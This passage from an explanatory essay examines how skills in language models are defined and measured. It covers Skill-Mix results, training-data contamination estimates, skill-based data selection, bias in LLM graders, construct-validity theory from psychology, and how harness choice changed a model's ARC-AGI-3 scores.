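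One item required a text about duelling that included a metaphor, a self-serving bias, some everyday physics and a statistical syllogism, which is an argument from what is true of most cases to a particular case. GPT-4 wrote a duellist's boast that his victory is as certain as an object's fall to the ground, that he must be nimble because most renowned duellists are, and that only uneven ground could make him lose. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average when they tried four-skill items themselves.

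A language model grades each text. It gives one point for each skill, one for keeping to the topic, one for making sense and one for length. The tested model writes three texts for each combination, and only the best one counts. With GPT-4 as the grader, these were the percentages of combinations that earned full marks:

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
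| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since much stronger models have replaced all three.

GPT-4's scores fall steeply partly because the marking is all-or-nothing, an effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described for long sums. With partial credit, GPT-4 illustrated 96 per cent of the skills in two-skill combinations and 84 per cent in six-skill combinations. If it had an independent 84 per cent chance of illustrating each skill, it would get full marks on 35 per cent of six-skill combinations, not far above the actual 29 per cent. So most of the fall would occur even if combining skills were no harder than using them one at a time.

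*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) tests eight newer frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on different tasks. All eight did worse on a skill when the task also required other skills. The drops ranged from 4 to 10 per cent and were largest for planning. Researchers also use Skill-Mix to test training methods. *Skill Neologisms*, for example, uses Skill-Mix's ten published skills to train and test a model with only three billion parameters.

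Some models that ranked high on public leaderboards did badly on Skill-Mix. Tigerbot-70B-Chat ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on one leaderboard but got full marks on only 6 per cent of skill pairs, while LLaMA-2-70B-Chat got full marks on 28 per cent. Yu and colleagues suspect that developers had trained such models on material resembling the leaderboard's tests, and they treat the mismatch as evidence in favour of Skill-Mix. They may be right, but the mismatch could also occur if Skill-Mix measured something else, such as the ability to follow complicated writing instructions.

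### Were the combinations in the training text?

Yu and colleagues also wanted to know whether GPT-4 was only repeating combinations from its training text. The number of ways to choose five skills from a list of 100 is

$$\binom{100}{5} = \frac{100 \times 99 \times 98 \times 97 \times 96}{5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 75{,}287{,}520$$

With 100 topics, this makes about 7.5 billion possible requests. RedPajama, a public collection of training text, has almost 50 billion sentences, so the number of combinations alone doesn't show whether a model could have seen them all. One also has to know how rare the skills are.

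To estimate this, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 look for the skills and topics in random three-sentence passages from RedPajama. They removed the 17 most common skills. An average remaining skill appeared in at most 1.44 per cent of passages, and an average topic in at most 0.22 per cent. If skills and topics occur independently of each other, the expected number of passages with a given set of $k$ skills and a given topic is at most

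$$p_s^k \, p_t \, L = 0.0144^k \times 0.0022 \times 50{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

This is about 4.7 for four skills, 0.07 for five and 0.001 for six. At most 7 per cent of the five-skill combinations would therefore have appeared in the training text. In the strictest version of the test, which used only the rarer skills and gave no point for a skill that the answer mentioned by name, GPT-4 got full marks on 12 per cent of the five-skill combinations. Even if it succeeded on every combination that had appeared in training, more than a third of its successes must have been on new combinations.

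The margin for five skills is small. Yu and colleagues checked the independence assumption only for pairs of skills, and it is probably not quite true, because a passage about bad arguments may well contain several fallacies. If five-skill combinations were 1.8 times as common as the formula implies, all the combinations GPT-4 handled successfully could have been in the text. GPT-4 may also have trained on much more text than RedPajama contains. In a talk later that year, Arora assumed about ten trillion, presumably tokens, compared with RedPajama's 1.2 trillion. At that size, up to 57 per cent of the five-skill combinations could have appeared.

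The six-skill result is more robust. GPT-4 got full marks on 8 per cent of the six-skill combinations, and less than 1 per cent of such combinations would have appeared even in ten trillion tokens. But the test had only 100 combinations, so at most eight texts got full marks.

If the calculation is right, GPT-4 did not take these combinations from its training text, but it could still have relied heavily on familiar material. A text with six skills can have five sentences, so only one sentence has to show two skills, and the model could illustrate the other four skills one at a time, as its training text does.

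### Choosing what goes on the list

Yu and colleagues dropped some of the skills they found because a model might show them by accident. One was pied piping, the grammatical pattern in "Which house did she buy?", where "house" moves to the front of the sentence along with "which". They dropped others, such as situational irony (a fire station burning down, for instance), because they combined badly with other skills, and still others because they were too hard to grade, even for people.

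It makes sense to leave out pied piping, because a model should not get credit for ordinary grammar. Leaving out situational irony is more questionable in a test of how well models combine skills. Yu and colleagues based these choices on the skills and not on any model's score, so the test is not circular. But the scores apply only to skills that combine easily and are easy to recognise, and they would probably be lower for a random sample of language skills.

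The names on the list can also mislead, because Skill-Mix measures how well a model can illustrate a concept on request. That is the same as having the skill only for some skills, such as metaphor. To illustrate emotional self-regulation, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat wrote about someone who takes a deep breath before ripping out a seam for the fifth time, which does not show that the model regulates any emotions. Similarly, a model may write a neat example of modus ponens ("If P then Q. P. Hence Q.") and still reason badly about a contract.

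Some of the skills also overlap, so a request for five skills may sometimes amount to a request for four. The list classes the fallacy of accident as rhetorical and the statistical syllogism as logical, but it defines the fallacy as one that occurs in a statistical syllogism. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) adapts Skill-Mix and keeps only the literary and rhetorical skills, because the other categories overlap more.

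### Learning to combine from pairs and triples

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, asked whether small models could learn to combine skills from examples. They split the list into 53 literary and rhetorical skills for training and 48 others, such as logic and common sense, which they held out. GPT-4 wrote about 14,000 texts with one, two or three skills, all of which had earned full marks. The researchers fine-tuned two models on these texts and then asked for up to five skills at once. The results for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on the held-out skills, again as percentages with full marks, were:

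| Texts used for fine-tuning | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 28 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| One skill each | 87 | 43 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| One or two skills | 95 | 75 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| One, two or three skills | 96 | 78 | 37 | 9 | 2 |

The second row is a control, in which training on single skills made the model much better at each skill but hardly better at combining three, so the improvement from 5 to 37 per cent must come from the texts with several skills. The other model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, improved more, from 1 to 26 per cent with four skills and from 1 to 13 per cent with five.

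Zhao and colleagues infer that the models learned a "meta-skill" for combining skills in general. The evidence for this is weaker than the phrase "held-out skills" suggests. A footnote says that the held-out skills did appear in the training texts, but only one at a time. The split also separates rhetoric from logic, although these categories overlap. A model that practised combining the fallacy of accident with a metaphor has already had some practice at combining statistical syllogisms with other skills. The training may also have taught the models to fit several skills into few sentences, which is required for full marks. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the skills are closely related. They also did only one training run for each setting.

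The study gives some support to Arora and Goyal's idea that texts requiring more skills are better for training. After fine-tuning on 8,000 texts, including some with three skills, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat got full marks on 11 per cent of four-skill combinations. After fine-tuning on about 10,000 texts with at most two skills, it got full marks on only 1 per cent. However, these texts were written for the purpose, and Arora and Goyal's idea was about pretraining.

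### Groups of data that help one another

A list of skills would be more convincing if the skills on it affected how a model learns. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) includes such an effect in its definition of a skill. It defines a skill as a unit of behaviour with a set of data, such that training a model on some of the data lowers its loss on the rest. This definition is so easy to meet that even texts that share nothing but a random number would qualify, since training on almost any text helps a little with other text.

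Their definition of an ordered set of skills is stricter. An arrow runs from skill A to skill B if a model trained on an equal mixture of A and B needs no more data to learn B than a model trained on B alone. The skills form an ordered set if some but not all of the possible arrows are present. When the data is divided at random, training on any group helps the model learn every other group, so all the arrows are present. Random labels therefore do not meet this definition, although they satisfy Arora and Goyal's theorem.

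Many sensible-looking groups do little better than random ones. Chen and colleagues tried three datasets:

| Dataset | Basis of the groups | Share of possible arrows present |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions for a chatbot) | Type of instruction | 97.4% |
| Pile of Law (legal texts) | Source of the text | 3.9% |
| Natural Instructions (a wide range of language tasks) | Task category | 42.7% |

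With Alpaca, almost every instruction type helped every other, and balancing the types during training lowered the loss by only 0.007 more than random sampling did. With the legal texts, hardly any source helped another. Both sets technically satisfy the definition, because neither has all the possible arrows or none. Chen and colleagues treat both as failures because the sets are so close to these extremes, but give no cut-off.

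The task categories in Natural Instructions did better. A model trained on a mixture of English and Spanish tasks reached a 4.1 per cent lower loss on writing questions in Spanish than a model trained only on that task, although the first model saw a quarter as many examples of it. Training a model to match texts also helped it detect a writer's stance.

An expert would not have drawn some of the arrows. In three-digit addition, a model learned to predict the ones digit of the answer in 32 per cent fewer steps when it also practised the tens digit, even though the ones digit depends only on the ones digits of the two numbers. A textbook would probably cover the ones digit first and treat it as a prerequisite for the tens, so a list based on how people learn may be a poor guide to how a model learns.

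Chen and colleagues then used the arrows to choose training data. Their algorithm, Skill-It, gives more weight to skills that the model has not yet learned and to skills that help with them. On an artificial task that requires following a chain of statements, training with Skill-It gave accuracy about 36 points higher than random sampling did. On Natural Instructions, it reduced the loss on a target skill by up to 13.6 per cent compared with training on that skill alone. A three-billion-parameter model also did better on a set of standard tests after training on one billion tokens that Skill-It selected than after training on three billion tokens drawn evenly from the available sources.

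These results are good evidence that the groups matter for training, but a group can matter without being a skill. Suppose someone randomly divides a collection of tax rulings into ten groups and a collection of recipes into ten more. Training on one group would help with the other nine from its own collection but probably with none of the ten from the other collection. That gives 9 of 19 possible arrows, or 47 per cent, close to the figure for Natural Instructions. The set would count as ordered, although the groups within each collection are arbitrary.

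Chen and colleagues also tried to recover the skills in the artificial task without knowing them beforehand. Grouping the examples by the similarity of their text representations was at most 39 per cent accurate, while grouping them by how their losses fell over ten training runs reached 61 per cent. The way losses fall during training gives some information about skills that the text does not, but not enough to replace a list of skills fixed in advance.

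### Skill labels written by GPT-4

In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to name the skill needed for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition math problems. It produced about 5,000 names, many too specific to apply to other problems. GPT-4 then merged these into a list of 117 broader skills, such as "understanding of triangles", and labeled each problem with one of them.

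To test the labels, the researchers had GPT-4 choose the most relevant skill from the list for each new problem. They then gave it worked examples with that label before it answered.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Correct answers on MATH |
|---|---|
| Standard examples | 42.2% |
| Complex examples | 50.3% |
| Examples on the same topic, such as geometry | 50.3% |
| Examples with the same skill label | 53.9% |

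Didolkar and colleagues emphasise the gain of nearly 12 points over the standard examples. Choosing examples from the same topic produces 8 of those points, and the topics came with the dataset. The finer skill labels add 3.6 points, which is still a real benefit. GPT-4's labels also helped Mixtral, a weaker model from another company, whose score rose from 26.1 per cent with examples matched by topic to 28.4 per cent with examples matched by skill.

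Shuffling the skill labels would show whether they matter, because a model would then in effect see random examples. Didolkar and colleagues tested random examples on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-4 got 94.3 per cent right with examples matched by label and 92.9 per cent with random ones. On a test of about 1,000 problems, that is a difference of about 14 answers, which could be chance. GPT-4 was already so good at these problems that the labels could not have helped much.

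The experiments by Didolkar and colleagues show that problems with the same label make good examples for one another. They do not establish the paper's conclusion that language models have metacognitive knowledge, meaning knowledge of their own thinking. A mathematics teacher could sort the problems just as usefully without knowing anything about how GPT-4 solves them.

### Rating how much a question demands

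In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate how much of each ability a question demands. Unlike a single label, these ratings can show how difficult a question is and that it requires several skills. The researchers wrote 18 sets of instructions for raters, with levels from 0 to "5 or more" and sample questions for each level. Eleven of the sets cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge.

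In a well-known puzzle from psychology, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This puzzle may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The remaining two scales measure how unusual a question is and how much work it requires. A model may answer a common question from memory, or fail a long list of easy additions because of one slip. A separate rating estimates how hard it would be to guess the answer. Without these ratings, a researcher could mistake the effects of memory, length or luck for skill or a lack of it.

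A language model rated 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks on each of the 18 scales, which gave 289,944 ratings. For each of 15 tested models, Zhou and colleagues plotted success against the level of demand and used the curves to estimate the model's ability on each scale. In their example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a new question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4.

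This explanation is not circular, because the demands come from the question, the abilities are estimated from other questions, and a correct answer would prove the prediction wrong. Unlike a factor, a model's ability profile also stays the same when researchers add other models to the study. Zhou and colleagues report that the demand ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods that used the question text directly, especially for new tasks and benchmarks.

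But they also call such explanations causal, which goes further than the evidence. Suppose that questions with high logical demands tend to use unfamiliar notation, and that the model fails because of the notation. The ratings would still predict its failures, but better logic would not help it. To test for this, researchers could rewrite a question so that it demanded less logic but kept the same notation, and see whether the model then succeeded. The best predictions also come from a separate statistical model, trained on the tested model's earlier results with the demand ratings as input, rather than from comparing abilities with demands as in the example. The statistical model's success is good evidence that the ratings are informative, but weaker evidence that a language model fails a question because one ability falls short.

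*Scales++* (2025) uses the same approach to choose smaller sets of test questions, with GPT-4o as the rater. It keeps the 16 scales for abilities and knowledge but drops the ones for how unusual a question is and how much work it takes. Leaving those out may be fine for choosing questions, but it would make the ratings less useful for explaining why a model failed.

### When the rater resembles the tested model

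If a language model rates questions without seeing anyone's answers, its ratings do not depend on the results they are meant to explain. But a rater such as GPT-4o might, in effect, rate a question as demanding when it would get the question wrong itself. A closely related model would tend to fail the same questions, so the ratings would predict its failures well. Saying that this model failed because the question demanded a lot of logic would then mean little more than that a similar model would have failed too.

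Researchers can test whether a rater's scores reflect only its own difficulties by comparing raters from different developers and checking whether each one best predicts the performance of related models. They can also have people apply the same instructions. Zhou and colleagues report that their rater's scores agree with human ratings, which makes this problem less likely.

The risk is greater when a language model grades answers, because its judgement then becomes part of the result. In Skill-Mix with two skills, GPT-4 gave full marks to 94 per cent of its own combinations and 28 per cent of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat's, while LLaMA-2-70B-Chat gave full marks to 90 per cent of each model's. Yu and colleagues found that the LLaMA grader favoured its own family, and that GPT-4 also did so to a lesser degree. Didolkar and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the skill labels, solve the problems and decide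 whether each of its own mistakes was a failure of the main skill. Their finding that the labels reduced such failures is therefore less reliable than the rise in correct answers.

Zhao and colleagues repeated their grading with Claude 3 Opus, because GPT-4 had written the training texts and might have favoured texts like its own. Claude gave the fine-tuned LLaMA model full marks on 57 per cent of three-skill combinations, compared with 33 per cent from GPT-4. The size of the scores depended on the grader, but both sets of scores showed a large improvement from the training, so a bias towards GPT-4's own style can't be the whole explanation.

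Human graders do not settle the matter either, because people given the same definitions often disagreed about whether a text met them. Yu and colleagues asked five researchers to grade five of GPT-4's texts, each out of seven points. For a single point, the standard deviation among the researchers averaged 0.26, and GPT-4's grade differed from their average by the same amount. Yu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is about as reliable as a person, though with only five texts this result is tentative.

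Researchers can test whether the demand ratings contribute to the predictions by shuffling the ratings among the questions. The predictions should then get much worse, and if they do not, the ratings contributed little. Shuffling cannot test the names of the skills, because the predictions would be the same under any names, as they are for factors. To show that a skill is correctly named "logical reasoning", researchers have to compare it with what people mean by that term.

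## What would make a skill measure valid

A test called "logical reasoning" may measure something else that varies between models. Psychologists have faced this problem with human tests for decades. They call an attribute such as reasoning ability or anxiety a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. They disagree about what "measures" means here, and the answer affects whether a skill defined from results can be measured at all.

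### A network of relations

An employer can check a test meant to predict sales against actual sales, but psychologists can't check an anxiety test this way because no single observation amounts to anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, propose that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They call the system of laws a nomological network. Its laws connect constructs with each other or with things people can observe.

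In their example, scores on a questionnaire have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This could mean that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. But the scores also have a correlation of 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense the person is, and 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the person's thinking. Patients with anxiety disorders have the highest average scores. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. If the current theory of anxiety predicts this whole pattern, a psychologist can be fairly confident that the questionnaire measures anxiety.

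According to Cronbach and Meehl, construct validity is an issue only if the attribute is not "operationally defined", meaning defined by how it is measured. If a researcher defines deductive skill as the score on 40 syllogisms, the test measures that skill perfectly, so there is nothing to validate. The skill becomes a construct when the researcher connects it to other things through predictions that could be false, such as that models with more deductive skill write better proofs.

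### Valid for which conclusion?

The educational psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane judge validity by whether people are justified in the conclusions they draw from scores and in how they use them. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adapt Kane's approach to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. In their adaptation, a researcher states the intended conclusion, lists the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and limits the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

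People might draw several conclusions from the score of 36 out of 40 syllogisms, and each one in the table needs more support than the one before:

| Conclusion | What also has to be true |
|---|---|
| The model will get about 90% of similar syllogisms right | The 40 are a large enough, representative sample, and the model did not train on them |
| It will do as well with invented words | Familiar wording did not help it |
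| It can reason deductively | Syllogisms represent deductive reasoning well enough |
| A law firm can use it to check contracts | Checking contracts depends mainly on deduction, and the firm can tolerate the remaining errors |

On this account, a skill defined from results is acceptable if the researcher wants to draw only the first conclusion. The same score can be valid evidence for that conclusion but poor evidence for the last one. Cronbach and Meehl had already said, similarly, that researchers validate "a principle for making inferences" and not a test.

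The weakness is in the third row, because the procedure does not explain what deductive reasoning is. According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026), Kane himself accepts that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need the support of a nomological network.

### A cause behind the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, give a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury rise and fall. It would meet them even if nobody had studied how its readings relate to anything else.

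A skill that is only a set of results, such as competence at pronouns in Arora and Goyal's theory, can't meet the second condition. To make a valid test, researchers would have to find an attribute of the model that is distinct from the scores and affects them. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that validation research should study how an attribute affects test scores, not how it relates to other attributes.

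For language models, research on circuits comes closest to identifying the mechanism behind a skill. For example, there is evidence that models represent numbers on a helix when they add. That evidence supports a claim about addition, but nobody has found an equally clear mechanism for anything as broad as reasoning.

People usually want to explain a single model's success, as when they say that it solved a puzzle because it can reason. Even if the skill is a real cause, it may not explain that success. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a latent variable can explain differences between people without describing a cause within any one person. Similarly, a "reasoning" factor calculated from the scores of 60 models might explain why model A does better than model B, but this would not show that the factor operated inside model A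 when it solved a particular puzzle. To support that claim, researchers would have to study the processes in model A.

### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben, a philosopher at LMU Munich, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits research on language models best. He thinks the causal account demands too much. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning, and research on models' internals has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow things, such as particular places or arithmetic operations. He considers it too restrictive to stop talking about a model's capabilities until better evidence arrives, because such talk helps people describe and predict what models do.

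He complains that Messick and Kane's account gives researchers little help in working out what a complex construct is. A network gives them a definition of reasoning they can use without claiming that anything in the model corresponds to it.

He also points out that researchers can easily run more benchmarks on the same model, whereas psychologists find it hard to test the same people on many constructs. Psychologists have not set a high standard for validating their measures. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to use networks to quantify validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

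Freiesleben divides the work into four steps, with reasoning as the example:

1. **Describe the network.** He starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, solving syllogisms and planning, are at the bottom. Broad capabilities, such as reasoning and working memory, are in the middle, and a general factor is at the top. In his example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but be independent of emotional intelligence.
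2. **Build a benchmark for each task.** The questions should represent the task well and be absent from the models' training data. Two independently written benchmarks for sequence continuation should give similar results. If someone wants to use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, the scores should also correlate with success at tax forms.
3. **Check the relations between capabilities.** The reasoning score is a weighted average of the scores on its tasks. Researchers calculate it for all the models on a leaderboard and see whether it correlates with the other capabilities as the network predicts.
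4. **Resolve conflicts.** If the results don't fit, researchers revise either the benchmarks or the network.

Researchers often start instead by writing a benchmark for reasoning as a whole. Freiesleben warns that such a test can leave out important parts of a construct or measure things that don't belong to it. He cites *Measuring what matters*, a 2025 study by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, as evidence that many current benchmarks have the second fault.

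Describing the network before seeing the scores makes it much harder to define reasoning as whatever the best models do well. The fourth step is riskier. Some studies suggest that a model can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the theory doesn't predict. A researcher could blame the reasoning test, the memory test or the theory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine learning researchers are still developing good methods for designing them. He also notes that changing the network changes what "reasoning" means.

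With this much freedom, a researcher could protect almost any network by adjusting it after each failure. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require anyone who changes the theory or the scoring to test the new version on fresh data. Without that rule, the fourth step would let researchers invent skills after the fact.

### Evidence for a separate mathematical skill

Suppose that researchers give many models a benchmark of competition mathematics, one of mathematical word problems, and one of questions about passages of text. They want to know whether the two mathematics benchmarks measure a mathematical skill that is separate from reading. Here are two invented sets of correlations:

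| Pair of benchmarks | Supports a separate skill | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition problems and word problems | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Competition problems and reading | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Word problems and reading | 0.30 | 0.80 |

A test has convergent validity if it correlates with other measures of the same construct, or of constructs that the theory relates to it. Both sets of results meet this condition. A test has discriminant validity if it does not correlate much with measures of constructs that are supposed to be different. Only the first set meets this condition. In the second, the mathematics benchmarks correlate as strongly with reading as with each other, so calling what they share "mathematics" would be arbitrary.

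Cronbach and Meehl show how to calculate a minimum for the irrelevant variation in test scores. In their example, a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. By the same reasoning, if mathematical skill is by definition independent of reading, at least 9 per cent of the reliable variation in the mathematics scores is irrelevant in the first case and at least 64 per cent in the second.

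How strongly two benchmarks should correlate depends on how the skills they measure are defined. Solving word problems requires reading, so a sensible theory might predict a moderate correlation between a word-problem benchmark and a reading benchmark. A correlation of zero would then be surprising. Researchers therefore can't judge whether a correlation is too high until they have stated what they expect.

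The form of the tests also matters. If both mathematics benchmarks were multiple-choice and the reading benchmark required written answers, the correlation between the mathematics benchmarks could reflect skill at multiple-choice tests. A better design would test both subjects in both formats.

Differences in model size can also hide a separate mathematical skill, because they raise the correlations between unrelated skills. Similarly, in Freiesleben's example, reasoning and emotional intelligence would probably correlate across models of very different sizes, however well researchers designed the tests. Comparing models of similar size would be more informative.

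### Are correlations enough?

Borsboom and colleagues, whom Freiesleben quotes, reply that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." They also object that a network rarely picks out only one construct. Suppose that reasoning is defined as whatever correlates with working memory and with success at syllogisms. The amount of computer code in a model's training data might also fit this description, but it is not reasoning.

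Freiesleben replies that this may be a fault of the simple networks that psychologists have used. Richer networks would leave fewer candidates, and they are easier to build for language models. He also says that language model research suggests terms can be characterised by their relations, and cites work that measures word meanings in large collections of text. That work is weaker support, because we can't learn how reasoning and memory are related in a model from how people use the two words in relation to each other.

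He argues that a causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition for such a structure to exist. If no such structure exists, agreement still partly justifies using the vocabulary of human psychology.

Cronbach and Meehl note that two tests of the same skill can have a low correlation if a second attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. This might happen with two tests of mathematical skill if one rewards long answers and the other penalises them. A low correlation is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the tests measure different skills.

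The second half is reasonable, but it justifies less than people usually want. Barometer readings are related to wind, cloud and rain in many ways, so forecasters can use them to predict storms, but moving the needle by hand does not bring on a storm. Similarly, a good network of relations can justify calling a score a measure of reasoning and using it to predict other scores, but not claiming that a model succeeded *because* it has a lot of reasoning. Anyone who claims that has to show that something in the model produces the results, which is the burden Freiesleben hoped to avoid.

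Freiesleben makes a good case for using networks to define skills and decide what a benchmark should contain. Borsboom and colleagues' condition still applies to causal explanations. The two accounts are compatible, and Freiesleben discusses a proposal to treat them as complementary.

### Defining constructs by one another

A network may also seem to bring back the problem of circularity. If "reasoning" is defined partly by its relation to working memory, and "working memory" partly by its relation to reasoning, it seems that neither can be defined before the other.

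This kind of circularity is harmless if enough of the network is fixed from outside. In a crossword, crossing answers share letters, and solvers rightly become more confident when those letters agree. But they also need the clues, because without them many different sets of words could fill the grid and agree at every crossing.

Cronbach and Meehl likewise require that at least some of a network's laws involve observations, and that the steps from the constructs to the observations be explicit and public. They describe how the concept of temperature developed this way. People began with the feeling that some objects were hotter than others. They found that mercury expanded roughly in line with that feeling, that different observers agreed on the reading, and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Later, physicists explained the expansion by the movement of particles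 too small to see. By then touch, the original standard, was only a rough guide that people could correct with a thermometer.

For language models, the observations may all be of one kind. In Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety example, the evidence includes sweat, other people's opinions, medical diagnoses and another questionnaire. A network for reasoning could consist entirely of scores on question-and-answer benchmarks, all of which developers may have used to guide training. The scores could agree because of model size, a shared format or leaked answers. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour, because a rival explanation is less likely to account for all of them.

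The network should therefore include evidence that doesn't come from another benchmark of the same type. Researchers could check whether reasoning scores predict how often a model's work contains errors that a client has to correct. They could also count the steps a model takes on harder problems, or intervene on its internal representations. Cronbach and Meehl also recommend watching how people work through a test. If students often get mathematics questions wrong because they misread them, a low score may not mean they are weak at mathematics.

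### Borrowing a theory of human abilities

Even a well-tested network may not fit language models. Psychologists developed the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory from people's test scores, and Freiesleben agrees that it is "a non-trivial assumption" that the same relations hold in such a different kind of system. He still recommends starting with this theory because it is mature and well supported, and because people who hear that a model can reason will assume that "reason" means what it does for humans. That assumption is less likely to mislead them if the benchmark uses a human definition.

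The four human abilities that Ilić and Gignac tried did not fit benchmark scores well, and Freiesleben expects that the network for language models may end up different from the human one.

But this weakens his main reason for borrowing the theory. If researchers find no relation between reasoning and working memory in language models and remove that link from the network, then by Freiesleben's account they have changed the meaning of "reasoning". A company that then advertises a high reasoning score is using the new meaning, but its customers will probably assume the old one and expect the model to keep track of a long conversation. If researchers keep the human network instead, the word keeps its meaning, but they may have to conclude that no benchmark measures reasoning in these models. It might be better to give the revised construct a plainer name, such as "success at short logic puzzles",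 and reserve "reasoning" for cases where the relations found in humans hold.

### Equal scores with different causes

Two models can get the same score for different reasons. A benchmark might have 100 questions with two possible answers each, and the right answer might be the longer one in 80 of them because the writers tended to explain it more fully. A program that always picks the longer answer would score 80, and so would a model that works through every question and makes 20 mistakes.

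BERT's shortcuts on inference benchmarks make this plausible. Tests of people have similar flaws. Cronbach and Meehl describe a test of interpreting data in which scores depended heavily on a person's tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question was.

Correlations between benchmarks may not reveal that a program scores well by picking the longer answer. If the same writers produce a second benchmark in which the right answer is again usually longer, the program will do well on that too, and the two benchmarks will appear to have convergent validity. Researchers can distinguish the program from a model that has the skill by rewriting the questions so that the right answer is the longer one only half the time. The program's score should fall to about 50%, and the model's should stay near 80%.

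Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, which is what the speaker says on a given occasion. A tired speaker may make grammatical mistakes without having forgotten any grammar. (Arora and Goyal use "competence" for a success rate, which would be performance in the linguists' sense.) People often use this distinction to defend a language model, saying it failed only because the prompt was unclear or the answer was in the wrong format. This can be true. In Zhao and colleagues' MMLU experiment, for example, some models scored below chance because of the answer format.

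A model can also succeed without having the skill, by picking the longer answer or repeating one from its training data. Someone who explains failures by saying that the model has the skill but didn't show it should be equally willing to question successes. Both kinds of explanation need their own test. For example, if an unclear prompt caused the failure, a clearer one should raise the score.

Cronbach and Meehl repeat a distinction that the psychologist Harold Gulliksen made about coaching pupils for an intelligence test. A rise in scores after coaching counts in favour of the test if the pupils' schoolwork also improves, and against it if only the scores improve. Developers who train a model on material similar to a benchmark could likewise check whether the model also improves at the work the benchmark is meant to represent.

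### One model with scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

A model's score can also depend on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. To play, a language model needs a harness, a program that passes the state of the game to the model, carries out its moves and determines what it can keep from earlier turns. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's newest model with two harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

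The best scores were 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. These come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, but the gap is almost as large at the same setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
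| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with no reasoning effort and the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort and the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect in July, when an earlier model's scores tripled after the company turned on retained reasoning and compression.

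The model's parameters were presumably the same in both columns. If so, a skill that belongs to the parameters alone can't explain why one score is 36 points higher than the other. Each score measures the model together with a harness and an effort setting. A language model can't play these games without some harness, so neither column gives a score for Astra alone.

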